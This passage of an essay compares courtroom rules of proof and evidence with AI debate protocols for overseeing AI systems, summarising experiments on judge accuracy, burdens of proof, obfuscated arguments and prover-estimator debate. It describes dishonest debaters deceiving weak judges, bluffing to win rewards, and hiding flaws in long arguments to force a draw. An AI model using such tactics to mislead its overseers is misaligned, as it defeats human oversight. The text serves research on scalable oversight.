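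The advantage depends on the arbitrator knowing that Ann is usually better informed and holding her silence against her. If both parties could prove a good case 60% of the time, the two procedures in this example would be equally accurate. The advantage could therefore disappear in AI debate between copies of one model, which often have the same information. People also may not hold silence against the better-informed party. Block and Parker tested Shin's account of how decision makers reason when the facts stay hidden, and their participants did not reason that way.

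Other models are less favourable to advocates. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) treats a trial as an estimation problem. The adversarial court bases its estimate on the most favourable piece of evidence each side can find, while the inquisitorial court averages a neutral sample. Neither method is always more accurate. The extremes are useful when errors in the evidence have firm limits, but a single outlier can shift the estimate a long way, whereas averaging dilutes its effect.

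*The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* (Demougin and Deffains) finds that the adversarial system achieves any given level of justice at a lower social cost. The inquisitorial system may still be preferable, because the parties' wealth limits how much they can investigate. Designers of AI debate can largely avoid this problem by giving both debaters the same computing budget.

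### What the models leave out

The models mostly treat evidence as already existing, with the parties either showing or hiding it. Damaska criticizes adversarial fact-finding partly because the parties change the evidence while preparing it. When a lawyer interviews a witness before the trial, the witness senses that the lawyer wants a particular story and may unconsciously fill gaps in memory to fit it. By the trial, these additions feel like real memories, so the witness can mislead the court without lying.

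Some facts never reach the court. A witness answering narrow questions cannot volunteer other information, and both sides may prefer not to raise a relevant matter. In the holiday debate described earlier, Alaska's mosquitoes would go unmentioned if Alice knew about them and Bob did not. If Bali had mosquitoes too, both debaters might keep quiet about them. The fact-finder has to listen passively and may be unable to ask a question when the answer would help.

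Letting the judge ask questions is an easy change to make in AI debate, but it may not help much. In preliminary tests with one AI model, Elasky and colleagues found no significant effect on accuracy.

Damaska guessed that inquisitorial trials bring out somewhat more information in total but that this information could be less reliable, and he did not conclude that the inquisitorial system was better. In an inquisitorial trial, the judge questions the witnesses, so they need to read the case file first and will form a theory from it. That theory shapes the questions and may make the judge more receptive to answers that fit it. Under the adversarial system, a fact-finder who knows nothing of the case can suspend judgement for longer.

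### Rules that serve other aims

If the experiments are inconclusive, centuries of use in court don't settle whether the rules help find the truth, because the rules may have survived by serving some purpose other than accuracy.

The clearest examples are privileges. A lawyer generally does not have to reveal what a client said in confidence, and a spouse can often keep marital conversations out of court. These rules exclude relevant evidence to protect relationships. Time limits on lawsuits bar even good claims to give people some finality. In a criminal trial, requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt means that more guilty people are acquitted so that fewer innocent people are convicted.

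Legitimacy is another aim of courtroom procedure. Thibaut and Walker found that students in the United States, England, France and Germany preferred adversarial presentation when they could choose. In another experiment, participants in a dispute were more satisfied when there were two lawyers instead of one, when the lawyer was on the client's side, and when the client had chosen the lawyer. Diamond and Zeisel were impressed by the preference in countries that don't use the adversarial system, but they doubted that students could represent adults in general. Such preferences could keep a procedure in use for a very long time without making it more accurate.

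A rule's survival would be better evidence that it works if courts regularly learned of their mistakes and changed the rules that caused them, but they seldom do. A legislator or trial judge who wrongly believes that a certain kind of evidence misleads juries may never find out.

This objection is stronger against some rules than others. The stated purpose of the American federal rules of evidence is to ascertain the truth and secure a just determination, and courts interpret privileges narrowly because they hide the truth. Designers of AI debate can therefore leave out privileges and time limits and concentrate on rules aimed at accuracy. But even those rules could rest on mistaken assumptions about psychology, so each one still needs testing.

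Even a clear experimental result would not settle which system a country should use, because, as Damaska observed, a society may reasonably prefer a less accurate procedure for the sake of other values. AI training involves no accused person with rights to protect, so accuracy can matter more there than in a criminal court.

### Human debaters and a story the judge has not read

The first experiment to show a benefit from debate on a realistic task used people as debaters. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited 19 people at New York University, including 12 undergraduates from its debate team. The researchers took questions from a reading comprehension test based on science fiction stories, choosing ones that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but careful readers answered correctly.

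Each question had one right answer and one tempting wrong answer, which the researchers assigned to the two debaters at random. Both debaters could read the whole story, but the judge saw only what they wrote, up to 750 characters per turn. Up to 250 of those characters could be quotations, which the software marked as genuine. After each round, the judge could comment, ask questions and state how probable each answer seemed, and then continue or stop. In consultancy, one person defended a randomly assigned answer, with twice the space.

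Over 413 sessions, some of them with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters, the results were as follows.

| Setting | Sessions | Judge's accuracy | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | −1.24 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | −1.20 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | −1.16 |

The ten-point advantage of human debate over human consultancy was narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.04). Human debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies. Because a few questions were flawed, Michael and colleagues estimated that even a perfect process would have reached about 92.5% accuracy.

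The scores are less encouraging. A judge who gave the right answer a probability p, after continuing t times, scored

log₂(p) − 0.05t.

A judge who put 95% on the right answer lost only 0.07 points, before the small charge for extra rounds, while one who put 95% on the wrong answer lost 4.3. Declaring even odds at the start and stopping there would have scored −1. Judges in consultancies scored worse than that on average, even though they usually picked the right answer, and judges in human debates scored only slightly better than −1. This was partly because judges were overconfident. When judges of human debates were at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time.

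Judges reached wrong verdicts for different reasons in consultancy and debate. In 52% of the wrong verdicts under consultancy, the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and there was no opponent to produce it. In 46% of the wrong verdicts in debates, the honest debater did not use important evidence from the story. Judges overlooked a clear argument by the honest side in 38%, and in 25% they stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other's opening statement. Each setting had only about 25 wrong verdicts, so these percentages are rough.

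The comparison is also weakened because the team collected debates from February 2023 but introduced consultancy only in June, and the participants changed over that period. Checks that partly controlled for these differences supported the result. Two earlier studies of one- and two-round debates on similar questions found no benefit, but their judges could skim the story themselves, so they needed the debaters less.

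GPT-4's results reflect the limits of a 2023 model more than the merits of debate. Dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time. Judges in consultancies were more accurate when GPT-4 defended a wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). It lied so badly that an opponent had little to expose. It also quoted much less of the story than people did, and about a third of what it quoted in debates was repeated.

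Michael and colleagues compared their protocol with litigation and listed familiar complaints about litigation: skilled advocates win with tricks, prosecutors usually have more resources than the defence, and lawyers ambush each other with evidence they have kept secret. The researchers thought that using copies of one model would remove much of this, and that AI systems could hold long debates that would be impractical for human litigants. They doubted that copying the inquisitorial system would help, because a neutral AI investigator would need a reason to seek the truth, and supplying that reason is the problem debate is meant to solve.

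Their experiment gave both debaters the entire story, so neither could ambush the other. That corresponds to the more favourable condition in Block's experiment, in which the honest party knew where to look. The 84% is therefore weak evidence about debates in which only the dishonest side knows the decisive fact.

### When the judge can see everything

Hiding the story from the judge also makes it easy for debaters to help, because they can show the judge evidence the judge hasn't seen, as the parties do in court. But an AI judge can often see the whole problem and still not be able to solve it.

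Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested both situations in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. (LLMs, or large language models, are the AI systems behind chatbots.) They used nine sets of questions, which covered mathematics, logic, science and reading comprehension, among other subjects. Gemini 1.5 Pro, then a leading Google model, played the debaters, and the judges were the same model or weaker ones. On every set, judges reached more accurate verdicts with debate than with consultancy.

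Half of the consultants had to defend a wrong answer, so letting the judge answer alone was a more demanding comparison. When the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, judges did better with debate than alone, but worse than when they were given the article. When there was no hidden article, debate helped a little or not at all. An opponent was therefore most clearly useful for supplying evidence that the judge lacked.

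In a further test, the AI system chose which answer to defend. A consultant that had chosen wrongly convinced the judge as often as one that had chosen correctly. With an opponent present, judges accepted correct choices slightly less often but rejected wrong ones much more often. Kenton and colleagues concluded that rewards based on debate would be less likely to reinforce a model's existing mistakes.

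In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues reported stronger results for judges that can see everything. In their experiment, described earlier, adding a critic improved the verdicts for three of five pairs of models. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from examples. An automatic check determined whether each solution was correct.

They scored judges with macro-F1 rather than simple accuracy, because accuracy can be high even for a judge that accepts every answer. If a model solves 74% of the problems, such a judge is right 74% of the time but detects no wrong answers. For wrong answers, macro-F1 combines the share of rejected answers that were wrong with the share of wrong answers that the judge rejected. It does the same for right answers and then averages the two results. In this example, the judge that accepts everything scores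 only about 0.42 out of 1.

On this measure, debate beat consultancy by 14 and 16 points for the two pairs that worked on puzzles. For the successful pair on programming problems, the gain was 14 points with the original instructions to the judge and 7 with simpler ones. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. The share they accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right answers they rejected barely changed. This pattern is valuable for training because accepting a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat the mistake, whereas rejecting a right one wastes a reward.

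In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge alone at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. Reviewers who read samples of the judges' correct verdicts found such checking in at least nine out of ten debates for these pairs. One of the unsuccessful judges, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, checked the solution in 82% of consultancies, but only 31% of the time once a critic joined in. Its critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, so the judge gained nothing in return for checking less.

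With only five pairs, this explanation is still a hypothesis. Neither condition held in the two unsuccessful pairs, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a good critic is paired with a judge that doesn't check, or a careful judge with a poor critic. The successful pairs also contained the most capable models, so general capability might explain some of the difference.

For the successful pairs, argument after the critic's opening statement rarely changed the verdict. In 94% to 99% of cases, the judge reached the same verdict from the solution and that statement alone as it did after a full debate. Later rounds may still be useful in training, which Elasky and colleagues did not study. But for a single verdict on a problem that the judge can see, anyone who wants to add rounds of questioning has to show that they achieve more than one good objection does.

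## Who should have to prove what, and how firmly?

Suppose a critic claims that a program fails on certain inputs, the program's author denies it, and the judge cannot tell who is right. The judge still has to accept or reject the program. Courts deal with such cases by assigning one side the burden of proof, and that side loses if the evidence is insufficient.

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two duties. The side with the burden of producing evidence must put something forward before the other side has to answer. If a claimant offers no evidence on an essential point, the trial judge can end the case without asking the jury. The side with the burden of persuasion loses if the fact-finder remains unconvinced after hearing everything. The standard of proof is how convinced the fact-finder must be. Most civil suits require only a "preponderance of the evidence", meaning that the claim is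 more likely true than not. Criminal convictions require proof beyond reasonable doubt, and American courts use a standard between the two, "clear and convincing evidence", for some civil matters.

The duty to point to some evidence on an issue and the duty to persuade the court about it can fall on different sides. In England, an accused who claims self-defence has to point to some evidence of it, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. A debate protocol could divide these duties the same way. Bob would have to name a particular step in Alice's argument and say what is wrong with it, and Alice would then have to convince the judge that the step is sound. If Bob only complained that there must be a mistake somewhere, Alice would not have to answer.

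### Where to set the threshold

The right standard depends on how bad each kind of error is. Let C be the cost of a false acceptance and R the cost of a false rejection, and assume that correct verdicts cost nothing. If the judge thinks an answer is right with probability p, accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − p)C and rejecting it has an expected cost of pR. Accepting is therefore better when

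(1 − p)C < pR, or p > C/(C + R).

If a false acceptance and a false rejection are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, which is the usual civil standard. If a false acceptance is nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.9. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better to let ten guilty people go than to convict one innocent person, and Dhami and colleagues note that theorists derive a standard of about 0.9 from this ratio. Judges give similar figures. Contarino (2021), in *Reasonable Doubt*, reports that 124 American judges surveyed between 2007 and 2012 equated proof beyond reasonable doubt with 90.1% certainty on average. Federal judges had given an average of 90.3% in 1981.

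In AI training, C is probably larger than R because rewarding a mistake makes it more common, but it need not be exactly nine times larger. Elasky and colleagues found that false acceptances fell where debate helped. By this reasoning, that fall was worth more than an equal fall in false rejections would have been.

How strong the evidence must be to reach a threshold depends on what the judge believed beforehand. A threshold of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. By Bayes' rule, the judge multiplies the starting odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. From even odds, the ratio must be 9 to 1. From a prior probability of 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4, it must be 36 to 1, because 36 × 1/4 = 9. If the prior is 0.8 because the model is right 80% of the time, a ratio of 2.25 to 1 is enough.

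*Quantifying Burdens of Proof* argues that researchers cannot measure a burden of proof without considering prior opinion. Courts tell jurors to presume innocence but don't tell them what starting probability this implies, so two jurors who both insist on 90% certainty may require very different amounts of evidence. Designers of a debate protocol can estimate the prior by testing the model on questions with known answers, but they would have to update the estimate as training changes the model.

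### When the standard changes behaviour

The formula takes the mix of right and wrong answers as given. Louis Kaplow, a professor of law and economics at Harvard, argued in 2012 that this is a mistake in law, because people decide how to behave partly by what they expect courts to do. A lower burden of proof deters more harmful conduct, but it also discourages harmless conduct that a court might mistake for harmful. Kaplow concluded that lawmakers should set the burden by weighing these effects, and that the best burden need not correspond to any fixed probability that the claim is true.

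The argument is at least as relevant to AI debate, because training is meant to change the model's behaviour. Suppose a model can either work a problem out properly or bluff. The invented figures below show how the threshold might affect which it does.

| Threshold | Sound answers accepted | Bluffs accepted | Advantage of sound work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 95% | 40% | 55 points |
| Moderate | 85% | 15% | 70 points |
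| Strict | 50% | 5% | 45 points |

Working properly takes more effort than bluffing, so the incentive to do it in training depends on how much more often it is rewarded. In this example, the moderate threshold gives the strongest incentive, even if a false acceptance is so harmful that the formula calls for the strict one. A strict threshold might also teach the model to give only answers that are easy to prove. A court's verdict has to both settle the present case and influence future conduct, but designers can separate these functions. They could use a moderate threshold to reward the model during training and a strict one to decide which of its answers to rely on.

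### Do fact-finders apply the standard they are given?

A carefully chosen threshold is useless if the judge ignores it. *Standards of Proof in Civil Litigation* quotes Kaplow's remark that little is known about what probability fact-finders associate with a standard such as preponderance of the evidence.

In 1985, Kagehiro and Stanton compared ways of defining the three American standards of proof. Kagehiro's later review of this line of research, *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions*, found that stricter standards led to fewer verdicts for the plaintiff when instructions expressed the standards as probabilities, with or without the legal wording. The legal wording alone did not have this effect.

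Horowitz and Kirkpatrick (1996) compared five jury instructions on reasonable doubt to find better wording. They played a recording of a murder trial to 480 adults eligible for jury service, who deliberated in eighty juries of six. Some juries heard a version with strong evidence of guilt, and others heard a version that favoured acquittal. Each jury received one of the five instructions. For example, some were told that the proof must leave them "firmly convinced" of guilt, and others that they must not "waver or vacillate".

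None of the five led jurors to report a standard the researchers considered high enough. "Firmly convinced" came closest, and verdicts under it tended to follow the evidence in both versions of the trial. Jurors also reported lower standards when the case for conviction was weak, which is when an innocent defendant most needs a high one. Contarino concludes from such studies that juries given no definition treat the burden as little more than half as demanding as judges think it is.

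Later experiments also suggest that the definition matters. *Is Reasonable Doubt Self-Defining?* (White and Cicchini, 2019) found no statistically significant difference in conviction rates between mock jurors given an undefined "reasonable doubt" standard and those given either of the lower standards. But *Modeling the Impact of Extralegal Bias and Defined Standards of Proof* (MacCoun, 1984), which gave 321 people defined standards, found more convictions under preponderance than under reasonable doubt. In an experiment with 300 mock jurors (Cicchini and White, 2016), 16% of those properly instructed on reasonable doubt convicted, compared with 29.6% of those told only to search for the truth.

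Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2020) describe wide disagreement among lawyers as well as laypeople about the probability that reasonable doubt implies. In *Legal Standards by the Numbers*, judges gave almost the same figure for preponderance of the evidence as for probable cause, the supposedly lower standard that American police must meet to make an arrest.

In a debate protocol, the judge can state a probability, or vote several times on the same debate, and a program can compare the result with the threshold, so the decision doesn't have to depend on how the judge reads such phrases. This works only if the judge's numbers are accurate. In the New York University debates described earlier, judges were so overconfident that a program accepting answers at 95% would have let through more than twice the intended share of errors. Designers can correct for this by comparing the judge's stated probabilities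 with how often the judge is right on questions with known answers.

The timing of the instruction may also matter. Temple Law School cites a 1979 experiment by Kassin and Wrightsman in which jurors were more likely to acquit if they learned about reasonable doubt before the evidence rather than after it. An AI judge's decisions might also depend on whether its instructions come before or after the debate, which designers can easily test.

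### How debate protocols assign the burden

Under the simplest rule, a claim counts as true unless the opponent refutes it, so the opponent carries the burden of persuasion. Barnes and Christiano's physics debates worked this way. A protocol can also treat an objection as correct if the claimant concedes it or fails to answer it. The opponent then only has to raise an objection, and the claimant has to overcome it. This makes accepting a false claim less likely, but an opponent can exploit it by raising more objections than the claimant has room to answer.

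Another option is to keep a default answer unless strong evidence overturns it. *LegalHalluLens* (Yadav and Gurugubelli, 2026) describes a system that does this when reading commercial contracts. A small AI model first reports which of 41 types of clause a contract contains. A "skeptic" then challenges each report, and a "supporter" defends it using only exact quotations from the contract. If they still disagree after two rounds, an arbiter keeps the original report unless the evidence against it is strong. The system adds a clause that the first reading missed only if the debaters agree and a separate verifier confirms it. It cannot delete a clause that the verifier confirms is present.

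On 120 contracts, the number of nonexistent clauses the system reported fell from 524 to 287. The share of real clauses it missed also fell slightly, from 15.8% to 14.4%, so the demanding rule for additions did not cause more omissions overall. Mistakes about what a real clause said fell only from 642 to 641. Yadav and Gurugubelli tested the whole system at once, with its tailored questions and its verifier, so their results don't show how much the default rule contributed. They made additions harder because the models they had measured invented clauses more often than they missed them, but the threshold formula depends on how much harm each kind of error does, not how often it occurs.

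*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* puts the burden of proof on the AI system that makes a claim and sets a numerical standard for meeting it. A person asks for details and checks them. A running score starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/q, where q is an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes that check. The person accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the share of false claims they are willing to accept. They reject it if a check fails or the rounds run out first.

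Suppose each check exposes a false claim at least half the time, so each pass doubles the score. If δ is 5%, the score has to reach 20, which takes five passes. If the person carries out each check correctly only 90% of the time, a false claim may pass with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, and the person needs six passes. A true claim also has to survive all six, and the protocol guarantees only a 0.9⁶, or 53%, chance that it will, even if the AI system answers every question well. More checks reduce false acceptances, but each adds another chance of rejecting a true claim by mistake.

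The 5% is the share of false claims that the person accepts. The share of accepted claims that are false could be much higher if most of the claims submitted are false. The guarantee also depends on knowing how often each check catches a false claim, which is hard to establish for an argument in ordinary language.

### Twenty steps, each 98 percent likely

The rule that an unrefuted claim counts as true has a serious weakness. Suppose Alice gives an argument with 20 steps, all of which must hold, and each step is 98% likely to be correct. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so she should lose under a 90% standard of proof. But Bob has to point to a faulty step to defeat her, and if he can't tell which steps are more likely to be wrong, the step he picks is 98% likely to be correct. Alice therefore wins 98% of the time, even though there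 is about a one-in-three chance that her argument contains an error.

She can do even better by dividing the argument into more steps. With 200 steps that are each 99.8% likely, the whole argument is still about 67% likely to be sound, but Bob's chance of choosing a faulty step falls from 2% to 0.2%. The rule thus rewards obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater can locate the flaw. Buhl and colleagues explain that a dishonest debater can at least use such an argument to force a draw.

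The 67% figure depends on errors being independent. If errors tend to occur together, the chance that all 20 steps hold could be as high as 98%. If no two errors occur together, it is 60%. With independent errors, each step would have to be about 99.5% likely to hold for the overall chance to reach 90%.

Law has a similar difficulty, called the conjunction problem, which the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described in 1977. A claimant in a negligence suit must prove, among other things, that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury. Suppose each is 60% likely and the two are independent. A jury that considers them separately will find each more likely than not and decide for the claimant, although the chance that both are true is only 36%.

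Some scholars reply that the elements of a real case are seldom independent. Others, including Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo, argue that fact-finders compare the two sides' accounts as wholes instead of multiplying probabilities. Barnes and Christiano's later rules allow something similar, because either debater can dispute which answer is better overall. But when both accounts are long and neither has a visible flaw, the judge can't tell how likely a hidden error is by comparing them as wholes.

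If Alice had to prove every step beyond dispute, she couldn't win with such an argument. But many honest debaters couldn't win either, because the honest arguments in the physics debates could also run to more than 20 steps. Whichever side has the burden of proof, under an all-or-nothing rule a judge who has a small doubt about each of many steps must either ignore those doubts or reject the whole argument.

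### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proposes a way to measure the accumulated doubt. Alice, the prover, breaks a problem into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, does not have to find her mistake and only says how probable each claim is. The debate proceeds as follows:

1. Alice gives her answer to a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes.
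2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few sub-claims.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to every combination of true and false sub-claims.
4. The protocol picks one of these combinations at random, using Bob's probabilities, and works out whether the larger claim would then be true. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the opposite direction.
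5. Alice chooses one sub-claim, and the debate repeats from step 2. At the last level, a human judgement replaces the random draw.

Bob can't win just by doubting everything. Suppose he says a claim has a 10% chance of being true, but gives each of the five sub-claims it depends on a 98% chance, independently of the others. By his own figures, the claim is then about 90% likely. If Alice has said 10% was too low, she gains 0.8 on average, before the protocol scales the reward for that round. Bob can avoid the inconsistency by giving the sub-claims low probabilities too, but he then has to defend those at the next level. The available reward grows with each level, so when the debate reaches a claim that a person can check, an honest Alice can recover more than she has lost.

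Now suppose that one of ten sub-claims is false but neither debater knows which. Bob rejects the overall claim without locating the flaw, by saying that exactly one sub-claim is false and giving each a 10% chance of being the one. Alice has to choose a sub-claim on which Bob is wrong, but the one she chooses is probably true, and Bob has already called it 90% likely, so his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she uses the same kind of argument at the next level, his error shrinks to about 0.01. She therefore earns very little from an argument that would have won under the older rule.

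The remaining doubt now counts against Alice, who has the burden of persuasion. The paper proves that an honest Alice can expect a positive reward against any Bob if she knows the answers to her sub-claims and her argument is stable, a condition explained below. It also proves that for every dishonest Alice there is a Bob who keeps her reward low on average without using much more computation than she does. Each additional sub-claim at a level multiplies the computation required by roughly eight, so Alice has to divide her argument into small groups of sub-claims.

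### Why the argument has to be stable

An argument is stable if small doubts about its sub-claims cause only a small doubt about its conclusion. More exactly, it is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's answer has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong, however the errors are correlated. The first version of the paper defined ρ-stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 version corrects this.

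A chain of 20 steps, all of which must hold, has ρ = 20. A 2% doubt about each step can become a 40% doubt about the conclusion, which is where the 60% above came from. A majority vote can be much more stable. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two-thirds of them do. To reverse the result, a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the supporting ones, would have to be wrong. Here ρ is 4, however many studies there are.

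The paper suggests that ρ will be small in empirical science and in legal arguments, because both combine many pieces of uncertain evidence. This seems right for a fact that several independent witnesses support. But a legal claim as a whole fails if any one of its elements fails, and a case may depend on a single witness.

Alice loses if her argument is unstable, even if it is correct, because the protocol cannot tell a correct unstable argument from an obfuscated one. Buhl and colleagues say that the protocol gives no answer to a question that has only unstable arguments, which keeps false answers out but makes the protocol much less useful if such questions are common. Nobody yet knows how many of the questions that matter for AI oversight have stable arguments.

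### Checking a random part of the argument

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, introduced a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Bob no longer assigns probabilities, and checks a random part of Alice's argument instead:

1. Alice gives her answer, splits the question into sub-claims and says which of them are true. Everyone has agreed beforehand on a rule for combining the sub-claims, such as a majority vote, and her claims must yield her answer under that rule.
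2. Bob calculates how sensitive the result is to errors in the sub-claims. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses immediately.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities chosen so that he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one if Alice's answer is wrong. The debate continues on that sub-claim.
4. After an agreed number of levels, a person judges the one claim that remains. Alice wins if she was right about it.

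For example, suppose the agreed rule is a majority vote of published papers, and Alice defends a statistical assumption by saying that two-thirds of them support it. If the assumption lacks majority support, at least a quarter of the papers she relies on must be unsound or fail to support it, so Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of catching her by checking one at random. If she says instead that 50 papers out of 99 support the assumption, a single bad one would reverse the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. He can win by pointing out that her claim depends on every one of them, even if she has told the truth.

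The calculation in step 2 uses fractional block sensitivity, which is equivalent to the stability condition of prover-estimator debate. With d levels, Bob catches a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. If ρ is 4 and there are three levels, that probability is at least 1/64, so about 190 repetitions would catch a wrong answer 95% of the time. With 99 sub-claims at each level, checking everything would mean judging almost a million.

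The saving disappears if every sub-claim must be true, as in a long mathematical proof. ρ then equals the number of sub-claims, and the required number of repetitions grows as fast as the number of claims to check.

The repetitions are harmless to an honest Alice only if nobody makes a mistake. Li and colleagues treat the human judgements as correct by definition and assume that Alice can answer every sub-claim. If each run had a 1% chance of an innocent error and a single loss meant rejection, Alice would get through 190 runs only about 15% of the time. A practical version would have to allow some losses, as courts allow some doubt.

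The new protocol has a stronger guarantee than prover-estimator debate. On every question, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's and succeeds only on average over many questions. Li and colleagues expect this difference to make training more stable. They also prove that no protocol can use far fewer than ρᵈ human judgements if it treats them as a black box, with no assumptions about how they relate to one another. Further progress would therefore require assumptions about how people judge.

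### Who speaks first and last

Speaking order can make a burden easier or harder to meet. In many American courts, the side with the burden of persuasion opens the case and gives the first and last closing speeches. The usual justification is that this compensates for the harder task. English criminal courts instead let the defence speak last.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested how speaking order affects an AI judge. Four AI models debated 145 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, and each debater had three turns. In the simultaneous format, neither debater could see the other's argument for the current round. In the sequential format, the second speaker could answer the first speaker's latest argument, but the first speaker could not answer the second's final turn.

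Each of the six pairs of models held 290 sequential debates, and the researchers alternated which model spoke first. If order had no effect, the second speaker should have won about 145 of them, but it won significantly more in five of the six pairs. Order therefore affected the verdicts, but the questions had no agreed right answers, so the experiment could not measure how much accuracy suffered. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, also chose the same position in about 86% of the sequential debates on a given question, so order may have been decisive mainly when the judge was undecided.

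Human judges don't necessarily favour the second speaker. In the detective-story experiment described earlier, they were right more often when the honest side spoke first. The two experiments differed in their questions and formats as well as their judges, so we can't tell what caused the reversal. But a designer can't assume that speaking last is always an advantage, or that it offsets a burden of proof by a known amount.

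The bias is fairly easy to reduce. Debaters can write simultaneously, as in Elasky and colleagues' rounds of argument, and the judge can then read each round in both orders. In a sequential debate, the second speaker's replies make no sense if the judge reads them first, so designers have to run the debate again with the speakers reversed.

Reversing the order is harder when one debater proposes an answer and the other criticises it, because the critic has to see the answer first. If the debate ends with the criticism and the judge favours the last speaker, the proposer faces a higher standard of proof than the designers chose. Designers can measure this effect by comparing how often the judge rejects correct answers with and without a final reply from the proposer.

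## Should prejudicial arguments be kept from the judge?

Under any standard of proof, the judge has to estimate how likely an answer is to be right, and some arguments shift that estimate much further than they should. Common-law courts try to keep such evidence from the jury. A debate protocol could exclude such arguments too, but every exclusion removes information, so a rule is useful only if it prevents more error than it causes.

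### The mistakes behind the rules

Evidence can be very damaging without being unfair. The legal commentary *Rule 403 "Balancing"* points out that if courts excluded the most damaging evidence, they would exclude confessions first. Rule 403, the broad exclusion rule described earlier, covers only evidence that may lead jurors to decide for an improper reason. For example, a photograph of a murder victim may show where the wounds were, but it may also make jurors want to punish somebody.

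The rule favours admission, because a judge may exclude evidence only if the danger *substantially* outweighs its probative value. In a note printed in Justia's *2013 US Code* (2013), the drafters advised trial judges to consider whether an instruction to the jury would prevent the prejudice, and whether the same point could be proved another way. If a plain diagram shows the wounds equally well, the court loses almost nothing by leaving out the photograph.

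Other federal rules address particular mistakes. A prosecutor generally can't argue that the accused has a violent temper and therefore probably started this fight. Jurors may overestimate how consistently people behave, or convict the accused out of dislike. The hearsay rule restricts using out-of-court statements to prove that what they assert is true. If a witness repeats a neighbour's remark that the car was red, nobody can ask the neighbour how dark it was, and jurors may not discount the remark enough.

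Lawyers may use some past convictions to attack a witness's honesty. But once ten years have passed since the conviction or the release from prison, whichever is later, Rule 609 allows the conviction only if its probative value substantially outweighs its prejudicial effect. This shifts the burden, which Rule 403 usually puts on the side that wants evidence kept out, to the side that wants the conviction let in.

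### When exclusion makes a verdict more accurate

Excluding evidence helps when the judge's overreaction to it would do more harm than losing the information. Suppose a judge starts from even odds and hears evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 to 1, which should raise the judge's belief to 60%. A judge who treats it as worth 6 to 1 goes to 86%, which is 26 points too high. Without the evidence, the judge would have stayed at 50%, only 10 points too low, so exclusion does better. A judge who treats it as worth 2 to 1 goes to 67%, which is 7 points too high, so admission does better. In this example, exclusion does better only when the judge would end up above 70%, which means treating the evidence as worth more than about 2.3 to 1.

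Exaggerated evidence distorts a judge's beliefs more easily than it changes the verdict. If this were the only evidence and the judge had to pick the likelier side, even the judge who went to 86% would pick correctly, while a judge who had heard nothing would have to guess. The harm comes when the judge lets the exaggerated evidence outweigh stronger evidence. Suppose other evidence favours the opposite side by 3 to 1. The judge should then be at 33%, but the judge who overreacts reaches 67% and picks the wrong side. A judge who never heard the exaggerated evidence would be at 25% and pick the right side.

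Whether to exclude a type of argument depends on how strongly it indicates that the debater is right and how far it moves the judge. Courts can rarely measure either, but designers of AI debate can estimate both from debates on questions with known answers. If debaters use a certain argument in 30% of debates when they are right and 20% when they are wrong, its appearance should multiply the odds that the debater is right by 1.5. Designers can then measure how much weight the judge gives the argument by showing the judge the same debates with and without it.

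### Can people ignore what they have heard?

When inadmissible evidence slips out in front of a jury, the trial judge usually tells the jury to disregard it. Experiments suggest that this instruction is not a sufficient safeguard, although *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* reports that appeals courts repeatedly accept it as one. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants. It found that inadmissible evidence reliably shifted verdicts in the direction it pointed, and that the instruction did not remove the effect. Jurors may comply better when the trial judge explains the ruling. When the trial judge admitted evidence over one side's objection, the dispute drew attention to the evidence.

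The judge's reason for excluding evidence matters too. In 1997, Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers found that mock jurors disregarded wiretap evidence if the judge had excluded it as unreliable, but not if the judge had excluded it on a legal technicality. This makes sense if jurors want to know what happened, because an illegal recording can be accurate. The content of the evidence also matters, since mock jurors in two experiments by Pickel, Karam and Warner (2009) managed to ignore neutral evidence but not unusual evidence.

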